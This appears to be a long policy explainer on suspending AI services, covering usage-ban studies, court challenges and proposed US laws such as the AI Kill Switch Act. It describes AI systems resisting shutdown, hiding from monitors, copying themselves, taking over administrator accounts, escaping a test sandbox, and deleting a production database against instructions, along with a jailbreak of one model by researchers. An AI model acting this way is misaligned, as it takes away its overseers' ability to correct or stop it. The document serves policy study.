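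That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only about 2.4% of these users released anything on an average day, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant fall. The economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output over four working days before and after the ban. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italians' code, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they couldn't recognise.

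Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day, and use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Other AI tools stayed available, including GitHub's coding assistant. The study therefore measured the effect of losing one chatbot on people who had alternatives.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found clearer harm. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Italians' coding output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and they took up fewer new programming languages. Novices lost the most output, which contradicts the earlier finding. Four days is a short time in a software project, so the longer study is probably the better guide to a suspension that lasts for weeks. The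 ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and people rely on such tools more now. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives more recent evidence of how losing a service affects users. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 within a day. The share of their code changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

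Users may therefore lose little if they can switch at once to a model that is almost as good. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody had built a business around it. The measure is also weak, because projects accepted more than 90% of the changes anyway. In a sample Hua checked, programmers had approved 95% of the accepted changes themselves.

Backup services can fail too. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but losing all three at once was unusual. One fault at OpenAI lasted about half an hour, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Grok's owner traced its outage to a data centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies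 that used computers there. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but the Memphis failure shows how closing one data centre to stop one assistant could disrupt others.

In a small experiment, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI models in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using all such tools for four working days, so they had no alternative to switch to. They postponed or abandoned some tasks, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Several also said they understood their own work better. One participant said she wouldn't have joined with a coding assignment due that week, so the study probably missed some of the worst disruption.

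Evidence about hospitals and banks is much thinner. According to CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote after the June order that British hospitals had been piloting the suspended model. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quoted a warning of "far reaching consequences" for hospitals, energy providers and banks. Neither statement measures harm, and a hospital should be able to do without a tool it is only piloting. An accident outside AI gives a better idea of what a sudden stop could do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations.

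### Choosing a smaller measure

European judges normally ask whether an order can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the harm it does outweighs the benefit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would write a similar idea into American law by requiring an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Homeland Security secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options than a shutdown when writing rules on what companies must be able to do.

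| Measure | What users would notice | When it might be enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slower answers and daily limits | Officials need time and the risk grows with use | Each answer is as risky as before |
| Removing functions | The assistant can chat but can't browse, send email or run code | The danger comes from what it does on other computers | Bad advice continues |
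| Earlier model | Different and perhaps weaker answers | The earlier model still accepts corrections | It may have the same hidden fault |
| Notice period | Nothing until the deadline | Hospitals and other essential users need time to switch | The risk continues in the meantime |
| Full suspension | No service | Nobody can enforce anything milder | Everyone loses the service, including people with no alternative |

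The developer in case A could probably use all of these measures, even though it can't correct the model. Ordinary software outside the model usually controls whether it can send an email or open a web page, so engineers could remove those functions without retraining the model. In case B the developer can't make these changes, and the host would have cruder options. It could cut some of the machines' outside connections or shut some machines down, but it might not be able to install an earlier model.

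A notice period could be short and apply only to some customers. Officials might close the public app immediately but give hospitals 72 hours' notice, provided the assistant could no longer act on other systems. Companies may need that time just to find out which of their internal tools rely on the assistant.

Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the assistant costs each of its 50 million users an average of 50 cents a day. Suspending it for a week of testing would then cost $175 million. If the assistant had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage during that week, the expected damage would be $10 million, and officials should let it run while they test it. If the chance were one in twenty, the expected damage would be $500 million, and they should suspend it before testing.

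Nobody would know the real probability, so officials would have to look at whether the situation was getting worse. If the assistant was gaining access to new accounts, case A could turn into case B overnight and a later order might not work, so officials would be right to act on weaker evidence. Somani and colleagues similarly argue that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. If the assistant had ignored corrections for months without gaining any new access, officials could usually wait a few days for testing.

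### Who can challenge an order, and how quickly?

The company that receives an order can usually challenge it, but the service normally stays down in the meantime. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

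Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how long the courts might take. The company received two designation letters on 4 March 2026 and sued in San Francisco on 9 March, according to *ICYMI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). It agreed to expedite the case, heard arguments on 19 May and ruled on 25 September. Even the faster court took 17 days to grant temporary relief, which is longer than many emergencies would last.

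To get such a pause, a company must usually show that it is likely to win the case and that without the pause it would suffer harm that money can't repair. Judges also consider the harm to others and the public interest. The developer could point to its 50 million users, and the government could point to what might happen if the assistant went wrong while nobody could correct it.

The AI Kill Switch Act lets only the company under the order use its appeal route. Hosts and customers would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, as Legion did over Fable 5, and show that the order had injured them. Lost business would normally be enough. A host might not sue, since obeying is safer than defending a customer. Users can sometimes win too. A group of WeChat users, not the app's owner, won the 2020 ruling against the American ban about four weeks after they sued. British courts are also fairly open to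 such claims, but in the EU's own courts a user would have to show "direct and individual concern", which is nearly impossible for one person among millions.

Officials don't always have to hear from a company before acting against it. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago seize, without a prior hearing, poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. But in 2013 the UK Supreme Court struck down a Treasury order that told financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat. The court found that the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond and had singled it out without good reason. An order telling hosts to cut off one AI developer would be very similar, so ministers would have to explain why that developer's model was different and why they couldn't wait to hear from the developer first.

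The developer and its users could also argue that the order violates free speech. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. The government could cite a 1986 Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment didn't prevent New York from closing a bookshop used for prostitution, because the reason for closing it had nothing to do with books. That comparison works only if officials object to the loss of control and not to the chatbot's answers. If so, the 2025 TikTok ruling suggests that judges would apply a test the government can pass.

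In Europe, the order's side effects may matter more. A Turkish court once blocked all of Google Sites to stop a single website, and the block also cut off a doctoral student's academic pages. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2012, more than three years after the block began.

Compensation is uncertain even for people who have done nothing wrong. American owners often get nothing for a lawful closure, and the EU pays only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Bank Mellat sued the British government for damages, and the two sides settled in 2019, ten years after the order.

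Governments have good reason to compensate some of those affected without requiring them to sue. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, Britain paid farmers more than £1 billion for animals it slaughtered, many of them healthy. Such compensation gives farmers a reason to report disease early. A similar scheme could cover hosting companies that did nothing wrong and hospitals that had to switch suppliers. Paying the developer would be harder to defend because it might reward carelessness, but paying nothing gives the developer another reason to hide the problem.

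### Could a government use the power against a company it dislikes?

Lin's finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic gave critics good reason to worry. According to Lawfare, the government said it was acting on legitimate security concerns and because it distrusted the guardrails in the company's products. The export-control letter arrived in June during the same dispute, and Mishcon de Reya observed that this may not have been a setting of "neutral regulatory oversight".

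Officials could easily use loss of control as a pretext, because every developer has some trouble correcting its models. OpenAI admitted to Italian regulators in 2023 that it did. An official could claim that a model that kept giving unwelcome political answers was beyond its developer's control, and a private threat to the model's hosts might be enough to get it taken down. The US Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not pressure companies into punishing someone else's speech, but to rely on that ruling, a developer would have to find out about the threat and prove it.

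Supporters of a new power can reply that officials already have older powers with few safeguards, as the June letter showed. A dedicated law could set clearer conditions, but it would reduce the risk of abuse only if it also stopped officials from using the older powers to avoid those conditions.

Detailed written reasons would help because American courts generally judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, not on better ones offered later. Anthropic said the June letter lacked such reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress about the decision behind an order, but it sets no fixed deadline and doesn't expressly require the government to give the company reasons. Officials could put details that must stay secret in a separate document for the judge.

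An expiry date makes officials justify a suspension again only if renewal takes some effort. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders. A stricter law could end an order after two weeks unless a new test showed that the developer still couldn't correct the model.

An independent body would have to run that test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license outside organisations to assess the largest developers' safety policies and risk monitoring. These organisations could perhaps test individual models as well, though some might also do paid work for developers. In an emergency, officials could issue the order first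 and give the testers a few days to confirm or reject its technical grounds. If the testers found that the model did accept corrections, the service could resume without waiting for a court.

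## What would proposed AI laws add?

American legislators have started writing laws for AI systems that their developers can't control. The states went first, and their laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go further by requiring the largest developers to keep a working off switch and allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order them to use it. That would help most in case A, where the developer can still switch the service off, and least in case C, where copies run on machines nobody has traced.

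### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest rules are for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every company under the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

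Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of stolen or copied weights. Even if nobody is hurt, a company must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The invented assistant ignores corrections openly and has hurt nobody, so in case A its developer would probably have nothing to report. In case C, copies might spread abroad for months before the law required anyone to tell California.

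New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The final version follows California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Negotiators dropped a provision that would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has also enacted a similar law.

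California and New York can seek fines, but neither state's law lets an official order a company to stop a model. The fines could still matter a little in case A. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own published plan. If the plan promised to withdraw any model that engineers could no longer correct, leaving the assistant online would be a violation. But the company writes the plan and could leave that promise out, and a company with 50 million users could easily afford the fine.

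California's legislature had tried to do more in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required a company to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a model that cost more than $100 million. The bill would also have required any host that rented a customer enough computing power to train such a model to be able to shut off whatever the customer was running on it. A government would need hosts to have this ability in case B, but most later American proposals don't require it. SB 1047 would have done little in case C, because it defined a full shutdown to cover only the copies that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

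### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. They presented it as a bill about AI that can cause catastrophic harm, but under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, whether a system is covered depends on money rather than on its potential to cause such harm.

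A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. With 50 million users, the invented developer would meet the revenue requirement if it earned an average of $10 a year from each, but it might not if most of them used a free version.

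It is harder to tell whether the bill would cover a new model, because it counts revenue "from such technology", which could mean one model or all of a company's large models. On the narrow reading, a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, so the law would not apply to its developer until January at the earliest. That reading would also have excluded Anthropic's Fable 5, which the government took offline three days after its release. A court might well prefer the broad reading, since the narrow one would exempt every model while it is new, when officials know least about it.

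The department could settle the point itself, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' usefulness for weapons and cyberattacks, and how companies make the weights available. Anyone using a covered system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes would stay exempt even if the thresholds changed.

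### What counts as an incident

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred.

| Covered incident | Must it cause harm? | Would the invented assistant qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | In case B, if the developer had tried to shut it down |
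| Conduct the developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes | No |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Only with evidence that it hid something |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | No | Arguably in case A, almost certainly in case B, and in case C if the model copied itself |

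The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions where the stakes are high, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

For a system that still works, this bill would be much better than most of the older powers. Three of the four incidents can happen while every user is satisfied, and the secretary wouldn't need a war, a foreign enemy or a breach of another law to act. The bill's threshold for a shutdown is also lower than the threshold for a report under California's reporting law.

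The secretary would still have to wait for an incident. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of one only when describing the milder controls that the department should consider making companies build. If engineers warned that their assistant was about to take over its administrator accounts, the company might have the tools to restrict it, but the secretary couldn't order the company to use them based on that risk alone.

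### What the secretary could order

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down wouldn't be due until 90 days after that, so companies might have to build the shutdown mechanism before seeing the government's advice on how it should work.

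Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is a long time for a system that might be spreading, and much longer than New York's 72-hour deadline.

The secretary could issue an order without a judge's approval after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to tell users, confirm that it had complied, and preserve the weights and operating records. The order would be a suspension because the developer could use the preserved weights to restart the model later. Investigators could also examine them. CISA would then check that the system had stopped, inspecting the site if necessary.

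Under the bill, neither the company's 48-hour petition to the secretary nor an appeal to the court in Washington would automatically pause the order, so the service would stay down unless the judges intervened. This is a sensible default for an emergency, but a mistaken order could leave 50 million people without the service for weeks.

Penalties would be far heavier than under the state laws, up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model could lose that much in 25 days. But the department could impose penalties only after notice and a hearing, and it would have to take good-faith efforts into account, so a developer that tried everything and failed would probably pay much less.

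### How the bill would work in the three cases

In case A, the order itself would be easy to carry out. It would apply to the company, so an American developer would have to stop its machines in Ireland and the United Kingdom too, without anyone needing to ask the Irish or British government for help.

The difficulty is deciding whether the situation would trigger such a law. The developer could argue that the assistant is still pursuing the goals it was built for, and that a failed update is a software bug. The government would answer that the developer's current instructions show what the developer intends, and that a system used by 50 million people, some of them asking about medicines or money, operates in a high-stakes context. The government would have the better argument if the failed corrections concerned something like medical advice, but a weak one if engineers had only tried to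 make the assistant's answers shorter.

Outside testers could try harmless corrections on a private copy and show that the developer had lost control, but the bill doesn't count anything that happens during "structured testing" as an incident. The test results could still support a finding about the live service.

In case B, the trigger is clearly met, because an assistant that has replaced its developer's administrator accounts has subverted a shutdown mechanism. But the order would be useless, because the secretary can order only the "covered entity at issue" to act, and the developer is unable to. The bill wouldn't cover a host that only rents out machines, since it doesn't operate the model or offer it to anyone. A cloud company that sells access to the model through its own interface might count as an operator, so some hosts could come under the bill by accident. The British amendments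 that ministers rejected in September would have addressed data centres directly.

The bill may offer an indirect way to reach American hosts. If the secretary believes that a company has broken the law or is about to, the bill would let the attorney general sue for "appropriate relief". A developer that can no longer shut down its AI is not maintaining the shutdown capability the bill requires. The lawsuit would give a federal judge the existing case that the All Writs Act requires, and the judge could then plausibly order the host to disconnect the machines.

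The developer's lawyers might delay this by citing another clause, which says that a technical defect corrected within 30 days of its discovery isn't a violation. They could argue that a judge must wait out those 30 days before deciding whether the company broke the law. Congress could fix this problem by adding one sentence that lets the secretary send an order to any company whose machines run the system, although the order still wouldn't bind a hosting company in Dublin that does no business in the United States.

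In case B, the bill would help mainly before the developer loses control. A company that had to build and maintain a shutdown system would be less likely to lose the ability to use one. The bill requires only a "technical capability", though, and doesn't expressly require drills or a switch that the AI system can't reach. The department could add both in its rules.

In case C, the bill would do little. A model gaining access to its own weights without permission would count as an incident, but an order to the developer wouldn't stop copies on other people's machines. Theft of the weights by a person wouldn't clearly trigger the bill, because the listed example is the system itself gaining access. Hobbyists running copies are exempt, and a criminal gang is unlikely to earn $500 million from running a copy.

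Models whose weights anyone can download raise the same problem from the start. Lieu said in August that the bill as written wouldn't affect them, though they might later become "part of the alert system" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He explained that once a company has released such a model, people can change it as they like, and the company can no longer fix their copies. The bill's text is slightly broader than he suggested, because it doesn't exempt these models by name. A company that earned enough from hosting one would seem to be covered and could be made to stop its own service, but everyone else's copies would keep running.

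### Would it have applied to the events of 2026?

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the government's use of export law to shut down Anthropic's models. As written, the bill might not have applied to either case.

All four kinds of incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI was running a hacking test when its agents escaped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out this gap. It also noted that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

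On the first point, the government could reply that the agents had arguably left the test once they left the sandbox. The bill says red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not OpenAI's controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would say that an agent looking for the answers to its test is still taking the test. The second point is harder to rebut, at least for the research model. Lawyers are having much the same argument about the EU's AI Act, and Congress could avoid it by stating that the exclusion ends when a system gets out of its test environment.

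The exclusion itself is reasonable. Testers provoke models into resisting shutdown so that developers can find the problem before release. If every time a model resisted shutdown in a test counted as a federal incident, companies would have a reason to test less.

The bill fits the Fable 5 case even less well. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards with a prompt, and it did what they asked. It didn't resist a shutdown, hide anything from a monitor or kill anyone. Weak safeguards against human misuse are dangerous, but they aren't one of the bill's four incidents, so officials who wanted the model offline would probably have used export controls again.

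### A switch for the company alone

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company would still decide whether to shut the model down, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

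This avoids the risk of a government abusing the power, but it wouldn't help in case A, where the developer already has a switch and doesn't want to use it. In case B, the law might have prevented the loss of control, but it would give officials nobody else to turn to once the switch had failed.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay. Paul told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican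 over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

Paul was right that a duty covering the whole economy deserves more than an evening's debate. The thresholds in the House bill answer part of his objection, since no small medical software company earns $500 million from one AI system. But the bill also covers companies that operate a system "that incorporates" a large model, so a very big health-software business might have to build an off switch into a product doctors use. For such a business, switching to a backup would usually be safer than shutting the product off, and the House bill lists that option among the measures the department must consider.

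Other senators wanted to act earlier in a model's life cycle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley a safety bill, and that senators expected neither these proposals nor Kennedy's bill to advance.

### Audits, reports and state law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), would create a federal system of safety plans, audits and incident reports, overseen by a new under secretary of commerce. These measures wouldn't stop a service by themselves, but they would make it much harder for a developer to hide that it had lost control.

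The list of critical safety incidents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles California's, except that it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, as an incident whether or not anyone is hurt. The item on access would cover a human thief, whom the Kill Switch Act seems to miss. The list also exempts less testing than California's, since only the item on deceptive models has an exception for evaluations, and that exception covers only those designed to bring out deception. An escape like the one in July would therefore fit this bill more easily. But the definitions don't say what loss of control means, which leaves the developer in case A some room to argue that it has merely found a bug.

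Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. An outside auditor would check each year that they were following their own plans. For the largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the plans were good enough. Its methods would have to include prescribing corrective action and checking that the company had carried it out. A developer that couldn't correct its model would have trouble passing that check, so an audit might reveal case A before an incident did.

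The auditors would have reasons to be strict. They would have to show that they were independent of the industry. They could also lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored their warnings about the problem. Companies dislike this kind of scrutiny. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier bipartisan bill. That bill relied on the same sort of organisation and set penalties of $1 million per violation.

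The biggest dispute is over what would happen to state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California couldn't then respond to a new kind of failure by requiring faster or fuller reports. The restriction, as Broadband Breakfast described it, wouldn't obviously prevent a state from passing a law that lets it shut down an AI service, because shutdowns fall under none of those three subjects. Developers would surely challenge such a law in court.

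On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more and override only weaker ones. The revised bill text had not appeared by late November. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that stops states from setting stricter rules, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The outline is the better approach for loss of control. State attorneys general have experience suing technology companies, and a state can amend its reporting law faster than Congress can. Developers have a fair complaint about having to report the same event by several deadlines, but a federal law could solve that by letting one report meet every requirement.

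None of these bills would do much to find the copies in case C. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closest. It would have the government's standards agency write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Networks that followed these standards could refuse unverified agents. This wouldn't make a stolen copy identify itself honestly, but it would limit the networks the copy could use.

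### Objections to a mandatory off switch

Some critics doubt that a switch would work against a capable system. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that models can disable the switch, hide their motives or copy themselves elsewhere, and that they have already been caught trying all three. Lieu (2026), *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, points out that even jet skis have kill switches. On a jet ski, a cord attached to the rider stops the engine when the rider falls off. The engine cannot interfere with the cord, and a good AI switch would need the same protection. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in July, so a switch that depends on such accounts would be much less reliable than the cord. The host's ability to cut the machines off is closer to the cord, which is another reason to include hosts in the bill.

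Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made almost the opposite objection. According to Giella, he said AI systems can't yet take over computers by themselves and become impossible to shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. He was partly right about July, since OpenAI did shut its models down. But monitoring alone doesn't stop a system. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert worked but the automatic stop failed. A developer needs both monitoring and a shutdown switch, and the switch is easier to test before an emergency.

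An off switch also creates a security risk, because a hacker, a hostile government or an angry employee who gained control of it could cut off every user at once, including hospitals. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and used them to open the circuit breakers, leaving more than 200,000 customers without electricity for several hours.

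The House bill reduces this danger by leaving the switch with each company. The government would send an order, so there would be no central switch to steal. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules. But the bill doesn't set security standards for the switch. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would be an obvious start and would add little delay in an emergency. Developers already have some means of turning their models off, so the added risk comes mostly from making shutdowns faster and more complete.

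Lawyers worry more about vague conditions for using such powers. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The House bill gives the decision to the secretary but is weaker on the other two questions. In April a coding agent deleted a software company's production database, which Lieu cites as a reason for his bill. The agent had acted against instructions where the stakes were high, so the deletion could count as a loss-of-control scenario and, on paper, let the secretary act against a model with millions of users because one company lost a database.

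The bill's only protection against an excessive response is the requirement that an order be proportionate. It doesn't expressly require the secretary to try milder measures before ordering a shutdown, although Lieu describes it as graduated by design, with a shutdown only "when nothing less will do". If the sponsors want shutdown to be a last resort, they could say so in the section on orders.

Vagueness also makes political misuse easier. The president can fire the secretary at will, and a federal judge has already found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. An administration that disliked a company could search its incident reports for a case where a model concealed something from a monitor, then cite it to order a slowdown. The bill would exempt companies' submissions from public-records laws, so outsiders might struggle to check whether the evidence was sound.

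Lieu answers that the government already has such power, in a worse form. He writes that in June officials had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would be clearer, but it doesn't limit the export-control power, so officials who couldn't show a covered incident could still send a letter like Lutnick's. His argument would hold fully only if Congress restricted both powers.

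Lieu responds to the complaint that a switch would slow innovation by saying the bill wouldn't affect how companies build their models. Mark Beall, who leads The AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will sell to more cautious customers. Neither offers evidence, but a switch would probably cost little for a company that earns $500 million from one system. An unjustified shutdown would cost more. The German broadcaster DW raised a different concern, that the law would still depend on private companies cooperating. The penalties would encourage them to cooperate, but cooperation isn't enough in case B.

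The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and voters who support the requirement may not trust the homeland security secretary to order a shutdown.

### The bills' chances

The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass it before the session ended. House Democrats chose him as caucus chair on 18 November, which will give him more influence over the agenda from January, when his party takes control of both chambers.

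A Democratic majority could pass the bill more easily, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Moran, a Republican, supports the idea, but Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything about AI. If Congress hasn't passed these bills by 3 January 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
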